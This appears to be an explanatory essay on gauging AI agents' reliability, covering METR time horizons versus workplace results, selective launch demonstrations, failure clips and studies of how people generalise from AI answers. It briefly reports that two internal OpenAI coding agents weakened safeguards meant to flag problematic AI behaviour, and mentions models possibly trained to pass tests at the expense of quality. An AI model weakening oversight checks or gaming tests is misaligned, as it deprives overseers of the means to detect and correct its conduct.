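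Differences between tasks probably explain much of the rest. METR found that GPT-5 always passed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others. A mixture of easy and hard tasks widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, even when the failure rate is constant within each group. Suppose an agent's half-life is 100 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its 80% horizon over all tasks is 44 minutes because it soon starts failing the hard half, but it keeps succeeding at the easy half, so its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours, nearly seven times as long.

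If an agent's failures cluster on certain kinds of work, users can learn not to delegate that work. It also helps if the agent flags doubtful results. Suppose an agent gets ten results in 100 wrong, and flags nine of these along with six correct ones. A user who can tolerate one missed error then has to check only the 15 flagged results instead of all 100.

The arithmetic above covers only how often an agent fails. Rabanser and colleagues derived their reliability measures from safety-critical engineering, where engineers also consider how much harm a failure does. EconoTimes reports that in October two internal coding agents at OpenAI weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A plain success rate would count that failure the same as a script that won't run.

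### Time horizons on benchmarks and at work

Naam argues that agents are far less capable in real work than the best-known charts imply. Using OpenAI's data and similar figures in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Naam compares two 80% time horizons, one from work inside a company and one estimated from the ECI. Analysts can estimate a horizon from the ECI score of a newer model that METR has not measured, because many older models have both an ECI score and a METR horizon.

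For the same model, the ECI-based horizon is 33 times as long as the one seen at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. For the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam also compares the company figures with the ECI-based estimate for the whole frontier on September 1, which was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That puts agents' 80% horizon at 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

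A 12-minute horizon can be consistent with agents completing nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, because success at OpenAI falls so slowly as tasks get longer. The table below shows a rough calculation that draws a logistic curve like METR's through the two published bands. It treats the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of their limits.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
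|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of the 80% horizon, 16 minutes, is close to Naam's 12, but it is sensitive to small changes in the data because it depends on extrapolating the curve to tasks a tenth as long as those in the shorter band. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would barely change.

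The table also suggests that the widening gap is less of a problem for the benchmarks than it seemed. From March to October, the implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months but faster than its original estimate of seven. The curve of success rate against task length became flatter, as can happen in METR's data, and this held back the 80% horizon even as the agents got better at the work. Naam may well be right that the 80% horizon grew slowly, but OpenAI's agents did not improve slowly at the tasks in these two bands.

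In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This matters a great deal for the largest ratios. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is nearly as long as the longest task in the suite METR used in early 2026, so nobody could have checked the conversion at that level. Extrapolating directly from METR's measurements gives about four hours by September, if Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of a little over an hour had doubled every 3.6 months from February. That is still 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, but well below 133 times.

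Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in Naam's data. That could affect the 133-fold ratio, which compares the best model from any developer with work at OpenAI, but it has little bearing on the 33-fold ratio, which uses the same model on both sides. Anthropic's public figures aren't enough to determine whether it is far ahead. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. That share can't be converted into a time horizon. More detailed evidence might be enough, but METR had to leave out most of what it found informative, and Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible.

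The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that no longer exist, or for an improvement that no code could deliver. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80%. If that were the share in both bands at OpenAI in October, agents would have completed 58% and 44% of the possible tasks, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44 minutes. This correction of about 2.7-fold is large, but far too small to explain a 33-fold gap.

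The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler considered it possible that METR's horizons are too long by a factor of 2.3. If they are, and if a fifth of OpenAI's tasks are impossible, Naam's figure of 33 falls to about five. OpenAI's staff would probably also finish a job faster than the newcomers whom METR times, so the same job would count as a shorter task at OpenAI, which would narrow the real gap further.

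These corrections leave the exact ratio very uncertain, but they probably don't remove the gap. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason not to use METR's chart to estimate a workplace horizon, but it is much weaker evidence that progress at work is slow.

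### When passing the test is not enough

Part of the gap comes from what counts as success. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, uses real problems from open-source software projects and counts a code change as a success if it passes automatic tests. METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, to review changes that had passed. They rejected about half, for reasons such as poor code quality and ignoring the project's conventions.

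At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 80% of tasks would satisfy the maintainers on only 40%. If they rejected half of the passing changes even on the shortest tasks, the agent would have no 80% horizon by their standard, because its success rate would never exceed 50%. The rejected changes may still be useful, since maintainers often ask human contributors for revisions too, and a change that fixes the bug may need only a few minutes of tidying. But an employer who expects finished work will get it much less often than the agent passes the tests.

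METR found a similar difference on other tasks. In its original time-horizon study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR says that in follow-up work their performance dropped substantially when it judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. A stricter standard doesn't necessarily slow the measured pace of improvement. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing changes, the number they accepted would grow at the same rate as the number that passed. Progress would look slower to maintainers only if they rejected a growing share, for example because developers trained models to pass tests at the expense of readable code.

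Some research work has no automatic test. For the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. They considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The evaluation designs had still improved. METR rated models' performance as "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A manager who counted only useful designs would have found none in either year and might have concluded that nothing had changed. If quality keeps rising, the count could stay at zero for several more months and then climb quickly. People who judge agents by whether they can replace a person on a task will tend to notice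 such progress late.

It is unclear whether the improvement will continue at the pace seen in coding. Developers have made much of their progress in coding through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This method is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because success is hard to define and may take months to confirm. Progress on such tasks is difficult to measure for the same reasons, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends to remain hard to establish.

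OpenAI's interviews contain some early signs of change here. Researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the models. These are impressions from inside one company, and helping to produce an insight is easier than choosing what to work on.

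## What demonstrations showed and what followed

OpenAI can estimate how often its agents succeed because it has records of what its researchers asked them to do. Most people have to judge agents from launch videos and other users' posts, which can be genuine and still reveal very little about how often a system works.

### Choosing what viewers see

Suppose a system succeeds at a task one time in five, and its developer films ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one good take is 89%. For a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the chance is

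1 − (1 − p)^n

Even a system that succeeds only one time in 20 has a 90% chance of producing a good take in 45 attempts.

A viewer therefore learns little from the best take. Suppose a viewer thinks an agent's success rate is equally likely to be 20% or 90%, and the developer shows the best of ten attempts. The probability of at least one success is 89% for the weak agent and almost 100% for the strong one, so a successful video should raise the viewer's probability that the agent is the strong one from 50% to just 53%. A success in a single, unselected attempt would justify raising it to 82%.

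Selection can happen without any intent to mislead. If 1,000 people ask an agent for something it manages 1% of the time, about ten will get a result worth posting, and the rest will have much less reason to post.

Developers also choose which tasks to show. Intelligent Jello's *Seeing is not Believing with AI*, a 2024 essay about video-generating models, points out that viewers who see clips of football and baseball assume the model handles all sports well, when it may be hopeless at basketball. The essay adds that viewers don't know what the creator was trying to make. Its author often prompted a model dozens of times without getting the intended result, though any single output would have impressed someone who didn't know the goal.

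### What else a video can hide

Editing can make several partial successes look like one complete run. If a job has five steps and an agent has a 70% chance of completing each, it finishes the whole job in about one run out of six. But a developer who can restart from any step needs only about seven single-step attempts to film all five, and can then join the clips. Cuts also remove waiting time, which may determine whether the agent is worth using.

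A person out of sight may be controlling the robot in a video. Quartz explains that this technique, called teleoperation, dates from the 1940s and has the robot mimic a person's hand movements. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* reports that some of the most impressive humanoid robot demonstrations rely on it.

Preparation is harder to spot. A developer may have mapped the route, arranged the objects or rehearsed the prompt, and success then shows little about how the agent would perform in unfamiliar conditions. Someone may also have corrected the agent halfway through. Intelligent Jello notes that AI video clips often leave it unclear whether a model worked from a written prompt alone or did the much easier task of altering existing footage.

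The cost of the failed attempts is usually missing too. If an attempt costs $20 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $200 on average, plus the time someone spends checking which attempts failed.

Quartz reports that after viewers caught Tesla using teleoperation, robot makers began stating in their videos that the robot was operating autonomously. If true, the statement rules out a hidden operator, but the robot may still have needed 50 takes.

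### Six demonstrations and what came after them

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. According to the tagline, the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, later testified that the team had picked the route in advance and used 3D mapping, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. He said drivers took over during test runs, and a car hit a fence when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside. He also said the video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get in 2016.

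Evidence of this was available within months, because companies testing self-driving cars in California must report how often their drivers take over. Tesla reported 182 takeovers in 550 miles for 2016, or about one every three miles. According to Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, all but a handful of the takeovers came from four cars over one long weekend in October. An article on Consumer Watchdog's website says Tesla drove 96% of the 550 miles in three rainy days, mainly to film advertising.

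The selection formula shows how such a record can still yield a flawless video. If takeovers came at random, averaging one every three miles, a ten-mile drive would have only about a 4% chance of avoiding them. But in 55 such drives, which total 550 miles, the chance of at least one without a takeover is 87%. This calculation is only an illustration, because real takeovers probably clustered at difficult spots that the team could learn to handle.

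How long the public waited for what the video showed depends on what counts. In October 2020, four years after Tesla's video, Waymo (2020) announced that anyone in its Phoenix service area could ride in a car with no driver. Waymo had given its own demonstration five years earlier, in October 2015, when a blind man rode alone in one of its cars in Austin. By August 2026, almost ten years after its video, Tesla's taxis in Austin seemed to be running without supervision, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). The Model X in the video appeared to be a customer's own car, and Tesla was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

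Driverless taxis still get some human help. In December 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that staff remotely move the company's two-seat taxis, called Cybercabs, when they get stuck, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

Google's best-known AI demonstration, a video from December 2023, left out a different kind of preparation. Its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's drawings and hand gestures and chat about them in real time, but it had received still images and written prompts, as Google (2023) explained in *How it's Made*, a post for developers. The team got it to recognise rock, paper, scissors by showing it pictures of all three gestures and adding a hint that this was a game. The video's description disclosed that Google had shortened the delays and the answers, but most viewers of a shared clip would not have seen that. In December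 2024, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users talk with the model about live video from their phones. Google offered something similar in spring 2025.

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folded a shirt in a video that Elon Musk posted in January 2024. Quartz reports that viewers noticed a hand slipping into the frame, which showed that a person was operating the robot. Almost three years later, Tesla still reports no revenue from Optimus. Musk's target for a useful version made at scale is now around the end of 2027, according to Modern Robotics. Tesla has often missed its targets.

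### The case of Devin

The follow-up to the coding agent Devin's demonstration is better documented than most. Its developer, Cognition, introduced Devin in March 2024, and one of the company's videos showed it taking on a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. The following month, the software developer Carl Brown argued that Devin had not done the advertised job and that the errors it fixed were ones it had made itself. The person who posted the job backed Brown, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*.

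Independent users could not properly test Devin until December 2024, when Cognition began selling it to the public for $500 a month. An engineer at Liquid AI gave it ten varied tasks on a chat application and described the results in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully succeeded only at the simplest task and partly succeeded at one other. The ten attempts cost $212 in total.

The research lab Answer.AI tested Devin for a month and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin failed at 14 of 20 tasks and succeeded at three, and the other three were inconclusive. Two of the three successes came at the start, so Devin succeeded at only one of the other 18 tasks. If the testers had stopped after those two, they could have honestly posted an enthusiastic review. They were puzzled that Devin could build working applications but struggled with tasks that seemed simpler.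 The time they spent trying to rescue failing tasks frustrated them more than the failures themselves.

Across the two tests, four of 30 tasks (13%) were full successes. The testers chose tasks that interested them, so this is not a general success rate, but a dependable agent would be very unlikely to score so low.

The Liquid AI engineer's opinion had changed by April 2025. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) calls the $500 a month a good investment and compares Devin to three to five interns per engineer. The limit was about five because the engineer still had to finish the agent's work. Devin still failed when a task became slightly more complex, and it sometimes failed on routine jobs such as upgrading a code-checking tool.

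That is a large change of opinion in less than six months, but it doesn't measure how much Devin improved. Cognition updated the product during that time, and the engineer also learned which jobs to give it. Rerunning the original ten tasks would have separated the two effects, but nobody did so.

By 2026, developers were using Devin widely. Amplifying, which tracks the use of AI agents, counts about 161,000 code changes that Devin had proposed in public projects. It also cites Cognition's statement that use by large companies grew by 50% a month for six months, which would be an 11-fold increase. Growing use doesn't prove that Devin is reliable, but companies are unlikely to keep expanding their use of an agent that fails 14 times in 20.

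### From computer use to errands

Anthropic was unusually open about failure when it demonstrated computer use in October 2024. Its Claude model could now operate a computer by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. In *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic (2024) reported that during filming, Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In another take, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Claude scored at most 22% on the OSWorld benchmark, and agents overtook the human baseline about 18 months later.

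OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025 and had an uneven record on errands. In July, OpenAI released its successor, ChatGPT agent, with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia. It too struggled to attract many users, according to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

The OSWorld results suggest that the general skill these errands require became common about 15 months after Operator's launch, but they don't show that an agent can now book a trip or find a townhouse nine times out of ten. OpenAI could test that by giving its newest agent the same prompts, ten times each, and publishing how often it succeeded.

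| What viewers saw | What tests or disclosures found | Comparable public system | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's car drives itself, October 2016 | A driver took over about every three miles | Waymo's driverless taxis, October 2020 | 4 years |
| Gemini chats about live video, December 2023 | The model received still images and written prompts | ChatGPT with live video, December 2024 | 1 year |
| Optimus folds a shirt, January 2024 | A person controlled the robot | None from Tesla by December 2026 | Almost 3 years so far |
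| Devin does a freelance job, March 2024 | It did a different job; later testers had 4 full successes in 30 tasks | Devin, useful with supervision, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Claude operates a computer, October 2024 | It scored 22% on OSWorld | Agents above the human baseline, about April 2026 | 18 months |
| Operator runs errands, January 2025 | It succeeded 3 to 10 times in ten, depending on the errand | Agents above the human baseline, about April 2026 | 15 months |

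In all six cases, someone who expected to use the ability straight away would have made Ruth's mistake of expecting too much of today's product. In the four software cases, someone who read about the early failures and expected to wait many years would have made Daniel's mistake. Coding agents changed especially fast. Answer.AI published its discouraging results in January 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that by September, Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year.

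The software lags of 12 to 18 months span two or three six-month windows, while the two physical cases took much longer or are still unfinished. This is probably partly because the physical systems had to be more reliable before anyone could use them. An engineer can discard Devin's bad code, but a driverless taxi can't rely on its passenger to correct a mistake. Harris reports that Waymo recorded 124 takeovers in 635,868 miles in 2016, or about one every 5,100 miles. That was far better than Tesla's rate, although Waymo counted only the takeovers that its simulations showed were necessary for safety. In spring 2026, Waymo drove 3.9 million miles a week without a driver, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. At the 2016 rate, that mileage would have required about 760 takeovers a week.

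The lags would also be longer under a stricter standard. The human baseline on OSWorld is 72%, so an agent can beat it and still fail more than a quarter of the tasks. For the live-video feature, the table gives only the date it became available, because no comparable test measures how often it works. If "dependably" meant 99% success on ordinary requests, probably none of the four software cases would count as finished.

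### Robot videos and stated success rates

*China is exploring humanoid robots for war* (Walia, 2026) describes how a robot named Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in under nine seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. A timed public race leaves much less room for choosing the best take than an edited video does, but it measures only one skill, on a flat track that the robot's team could prepare for.

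Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, including Hausman, are poor judges of what is impressive in a robot. Robots can perform acrobatics that few people could manage, yet "something as simple as picking up a Coke can" is very hard for them. So although the sprint is strong evidence of how well robots can run, it is only weak evidence of how well they can do housework.

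A stated success rate is far more informative than a clip. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. If the robot handled one part a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, so a factory manager could estimate how much human help it would need. The manager would still want to know how many attempts the figure covers, what counted as success, and whether the failures stopped the line.

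Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that tested agents on office work, also tested general-purpose language models as robot controllers in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It gave each model a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 70%. Its successes were therefore not just luck, but it was not reliable either.

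On video, the two robots could look equally capable. Suppose a clip shows three successes in a row, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. A robot that succeeds 96% of the time would have an 88% chance of producing that clip each time someone filmed three attempts, and one that succeeds 61% of the time would have a 23% chance. Over ten such filming sessions, the weaker robot would have a 92% chance of producing at least one. The success rates also need context, because one robot packed real car parts in a factory and the other worked in a simulation, on a wider range of tasks.

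### Games from a single prompt

Within an hour of GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, users were filling social media with things it had made from a single prompt. Many had asked for a copy of the game Minecraft, a ball bouncing inside a rotating box, or a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. These requests have become informal benchmarks because anyone can see within seconds whether a new model did better than the last one.

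Critics accuse developers of tuning their models to these tests. Developers have an incentive to do so because the tests are famous, never change, and attract attention at every launch. A developer that releases a model about every two months also has time to prepare for them. Even without deliberate tuning, a model may learn from the many earlier answers people have posted online. None of this proves that any particular developer has tuned its models to the tests.

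Changing the request would give better evidence. If a model draws an excellent pelican on a bicycle but a poor badger on a unicycle, the improvement is probably specific to the famous test. If both drawings get better from one release to the next, the improvement is more likely to be general. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularized the pelican test, has said that an excellent pelican would lead to follow-up tests with other animals and vehicles.

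Tuning could mislead someone who judges six months of progress by comparing two successive models' pelicans, because the pelicans could improve much faster than responses to requests that nobody prepared for. The games could mislead in a similar way, because Minecraft has many imitations with public code, and copying it from one prompt is easier than building a new game to a user's own design. A short clip also doesn't show whether the game still works after 20 minutes, or whether the user could get the model to change it.

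Earlier models couldn't make a playable copy of Minecraft from any prompt, so even one success in 50 attempts establishes a new capability. These clips are good evidence of what a model can do at its best, but they mislead viewers who take them as typical results.

### Clips of failure

People also select failures to share. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. That is almost the same as the chance that an agent with a 20% success rate produces at least one good take in ten. If a million people each use a system once a day and it works 99.9% of the time, it fails 1,000 times a day, and the funniest of those failures may reach a very large audience.

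In August 2026, a robot in China that was training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks (Landymore, 2026, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*). The clip of the crash doesn't show how many training runs went well, and developers expect falls when they push a machine to its limit.

Counts of failures without counts of attempts have the same weakness. Tesla's Cybercabs had eight crashes in the first two months of their taxi service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That would be one crash every 125,000 miles if they had driven one million miles by then, or one every 500,000 if they had driven four million. The number also doesn't show who was at fault or how serious the crashes were.

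In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the critic Motorhead (2026) reads federal data as showing that crashes grew faster than miles driven, both for Tesla's taxis and for customers using its supervised driving software. This is better evidence of a problem than a count of crashes alone. But Tesla's own safety reports for that software show that the share of miles driven away from highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Those miles are harder, so part of the decline in safety may reflect more difficult driving rather than worse software.

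Headlines can also exaggerate failure. TweakTown reported in a headline that Devin fails 85% of its tasks, but Answer.AI recorded failure in 14 of 20, or 70%. The 85% figure counts the three inconclusive tasks as failures.

One of the best-known failures of AI agents is Anthropic's Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let employees talk it into discounts. Anthropic (2025) wrote in *Project Vend* that it would not hire Claude for the job, but thought better instructions and tools could fix many of the mistakes.

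A second phase, with newer Claude models and better tools, largely ended the losses by December 2025. Over the same period, journalists at The Wall Street Journal tried the shopkeeper in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away much of its stock. The results differ because ordinary trading is a different test from a room full of people trying to trick the agent. Anyone who concluded from the first phase that agents couldn't run a shop would have underestimated them, but the improved accounts alone didn't show how easily people could still manipulate the agent.

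Claude's attempt to play the video game Pokémon Red is different because Anthropic streamed it live, from February 2025, instead of selecting the best parts. Viewers watched the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model walk in circles and spend days stuck in a cave that children get through in an hour or two. The model looked hopeless compared with a child, but it was far better than its predecessor from a year earlier. Anthropic said the older model had failed to leave the starting house, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already won three of the game's eight badges in Anthropic's own tests.

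In May 2025, less than three months after the stream began, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game. A viewer who had watched Claude wander and concluded that models were years from finishing such a game was proved wrong within six months. But some of the gain came from outside the model. The independent developer who ran Gemini's game gave it different supporting software, including more help with maps, so the two runs don't measure how much better Gemini was than Claude.

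These failures plausibly led many viewers to expect too little, because the failures were vivid and the later successes attracted less attention. But the cases don't establish this, because some viewers may have laughed at Claude in the cave and still expected a later model to get out. To test it, researchers would have to ask viewers for predictions before and after they watched, and compare their answers with those of similar people who didn't watch.

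### Why famous cases are a poor sample

The six cases can't be used to estimate what share of demonstrations mislead people, although several clearly did. Commentators follow up a demonstration when it causes a stir, especially if it turns out to be misleading. Tesla's video, for example, was discussed in sworn testimony because of a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Hardly anyone writes an article two years later about an accurate demonstration of a product that worked.

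The lags have a similar problem because the Optimus case is unfinished. The five finished cases in the table average 21 months. Adding Optimus raises the average to at least 23 months, and the final figure depends on when, or whether, the robot arrives. The median is less sensitive to unfinished cases, and for all six it is between 16 and 17 months.

But the median can still change a lot if the list is missing demonstrations of products that never worked, and people do forget those. Intelligent Jello describes the Rabbit R1, a handheld AI assistant that enthusiasts called an iPhone killer in January 2024 and that reviewers had largely dismissed six months later. Adding just two demonstrations whose promise nobody ever fulfils would raise the median lag from under 17 months to more than two years.

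Case histories also seldom record what people did because of a demonstration, but Intelligent Jello mentions one exception. After OpenAI showed the first clips from its video model Sora in February 2024, the filmmaker Tyler Perry reportedly halted $800 million of spending on a studio in Atlanta. Months later, only a small group of filmmakers chosen by OpenAI could use Sora, and the models of the time still struggled with people walking and talking, which most films need. Even so, the decision may not have been premature, because a studio takes years to build and lasts for decades. The investment depended on how good later models would become, and the clips may have been a better guide to that than the product's early limits.

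To get a fairer sample, researchers could record every launch demonstration from a fixed set of developers over six months, before knowing how any of them turned out. They could then repeat each task 20 times on the best available public system at regular intervals. This would cost far less than many benchmarks, and it would include the successes that drew little attention and the failures that people forgot, as well as the famous cases.

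## Experiments on what people infer from what they have seen

Experimenters can directly measure what people infer from a demonstration by choosing what each person sees an AI system do, then asking what else that person expects it to be able to do.

Inferring one ability from another usually works when judging people. Anyone who can pass a business-school exam can also count the letters in a word. Dreyfuss and Raux note in *Human Learning about AI* (2024) that ChatGPT passed a course in operations management at the Wharton business school but miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

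### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks described this mistake, inferring competence from performance, in a 2017 essay on why people mispredict AI. A performance is something a system has done, such as correctly labelling a photo as people playing frisbee in a park. Competence is the broader ability that the same performance would imply in a person. Someone who recognises the game can also say roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether people eat one. The image-labelling programs of the time could not, though today's models can. The distinction still applies to an agent like Operator, which built a playlist every time but usually failed to find a suitable townhouse.

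The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised a similar inference about the future. Early AI researchers took some limited successes for the first step on a continuous path to human intelligence. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky.

Brooks's warning is about how much a system can do now, and Dreyfus's is about how far its successors will get. Dreyfus showed that an early success is weak evidence of later ones, but he didn't show that later ones won't come. When Claude scored 22% on OSWorld in 2024, a sceptic could fairly have said that this proved nothing about the other 78% of tasks, but agents later passed the human baseline.

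People's skills tend to occur together partly because of how people learn. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues write in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) that people can learn from a few examples because they bring common sense about the physical world and its causes, while statistical AI systems typically learn correlations from large amounts of data. Common sense helps with many tasks, so a person who shows it in one probably has it for others, whereas a correlation that is good enough for one task may be useless for the next.

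### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use for such inferences the human generalization function. To measure it, they asked paid online participants how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The quantity of interest is

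change in belief = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

where *f* is the model, *x* is the question to predict, *x′* is the question whose answer the participant saw, and *b* is the participant's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will get *x* right. If someone's estimate for a metabolism question falls from 0.7 to 0.4 after the model gets a chemistry question wrong, the change is −0.3.

The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, participants usually didn't change their estimates. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs more likely to change people's estimates, and showed those more often. This means the full dataset overstates how often one answer affects what people expect, but it still helps show which answers do.

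Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. BERT, trained on the survey, predicted that the average probability of a person revising their belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the question seemed to matter too. If a model correctly answers a basic question about colour, people are unlikely to change their expectations for a complex chemistry question, but they are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong.

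These inferences can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. After trying both, a user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic but gives the second all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model gets everything it is given right and the second gets a third wrong, even though it can do everything the first can.

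To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's estimated beliefs with the answers of eight models. Their score gives more weight to misplaced trust when a mistake would do the user more harm. For a user who would rely on a model when more than 50% sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, at 0.569. For a user who needed to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, at 0.392.

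The reversal appears in the data but is small. At the 99% setting, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong. A rough calculation from the scores suggests that people would have given GPT-4 about a 63% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about a 61% chance on the questions Alpaca got wrong. Each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think. It is still plausible that people who see GPT-4 answer more questions correctly trust it more on everything, including the questions it will fail.

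Vafa and colleagues also compared how well people predict language models and other people. The test was much smaller, with 585 pairs of questions on high-school chemistry and logical deduction, and human answers from only 15 people. Participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. When the answers came from a person, the more confident participants were that the next one would be right, the more often it was. For language models, this relationship was less clear. This suggests that the same way of generalising works better on people than on language models. It doesn't show that participants deliberately treated machines as human, because they didn't know which they were judging.

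All eight models date from around 2023, and the questions are short exam items, so the models' particular mistakes and the ranking should not be generalized to today's agents. People's habits may also have changed, as the researchers expected when they recommended repeating the survey over time. Later experiments have tested related ideas in new settings but have not rerun the survey on current models.

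### Easy failures and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux tested why some of an AI's answers affect people's judgment of it more than others do. They hypothesized that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. If so, people should see failure on an easy task as proof of general incompetence and success on a hard one as proof of general ability.

In one experiment, people and ChatGPT, using the GPT-3.5 model, were given 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%, but how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. New participants then predicted either ChatGPT's answers or those of a randomly chosen person. For each ten-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of a person's success by 6.5 percentage points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2. They gave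 human difficulty about half as much weight for ChatGPT as for a person, when they should have given it none.

Next, participants saw ChatGPT pass or fail one problem, chosen at random, and revised their prediction for another. As expected, they lowered their estimates more after it failed a problem that people find easy, and raised them more after it solved one that people find hard. This is relevant to launch videos, whose makers usually pick tasks that would be impressive if a person did them. Seeing a system do a hard task will tend to raise viewers' expectations on easy tasks, which it may not be able to do.

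A field experiment showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. Some parents saw mistakes that a person might make, and others saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to install it and advice on baby food are equally useless, but the baby food answer makes much less sense. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more than the others did. At the end, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

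The groups also differed in whether they used Dewey afterwards, though few people in either did. About six of those who had seen the strange mistakes used it, compared with 15 of those who had seen the reasonable ones. Users rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so the parents who stayed away were probably rejecting a good tool. But the parents saw only failures in the experiment, so it can't establish whether they would have judged Dewey fairly after seeing a typical mix of good and bad answers.

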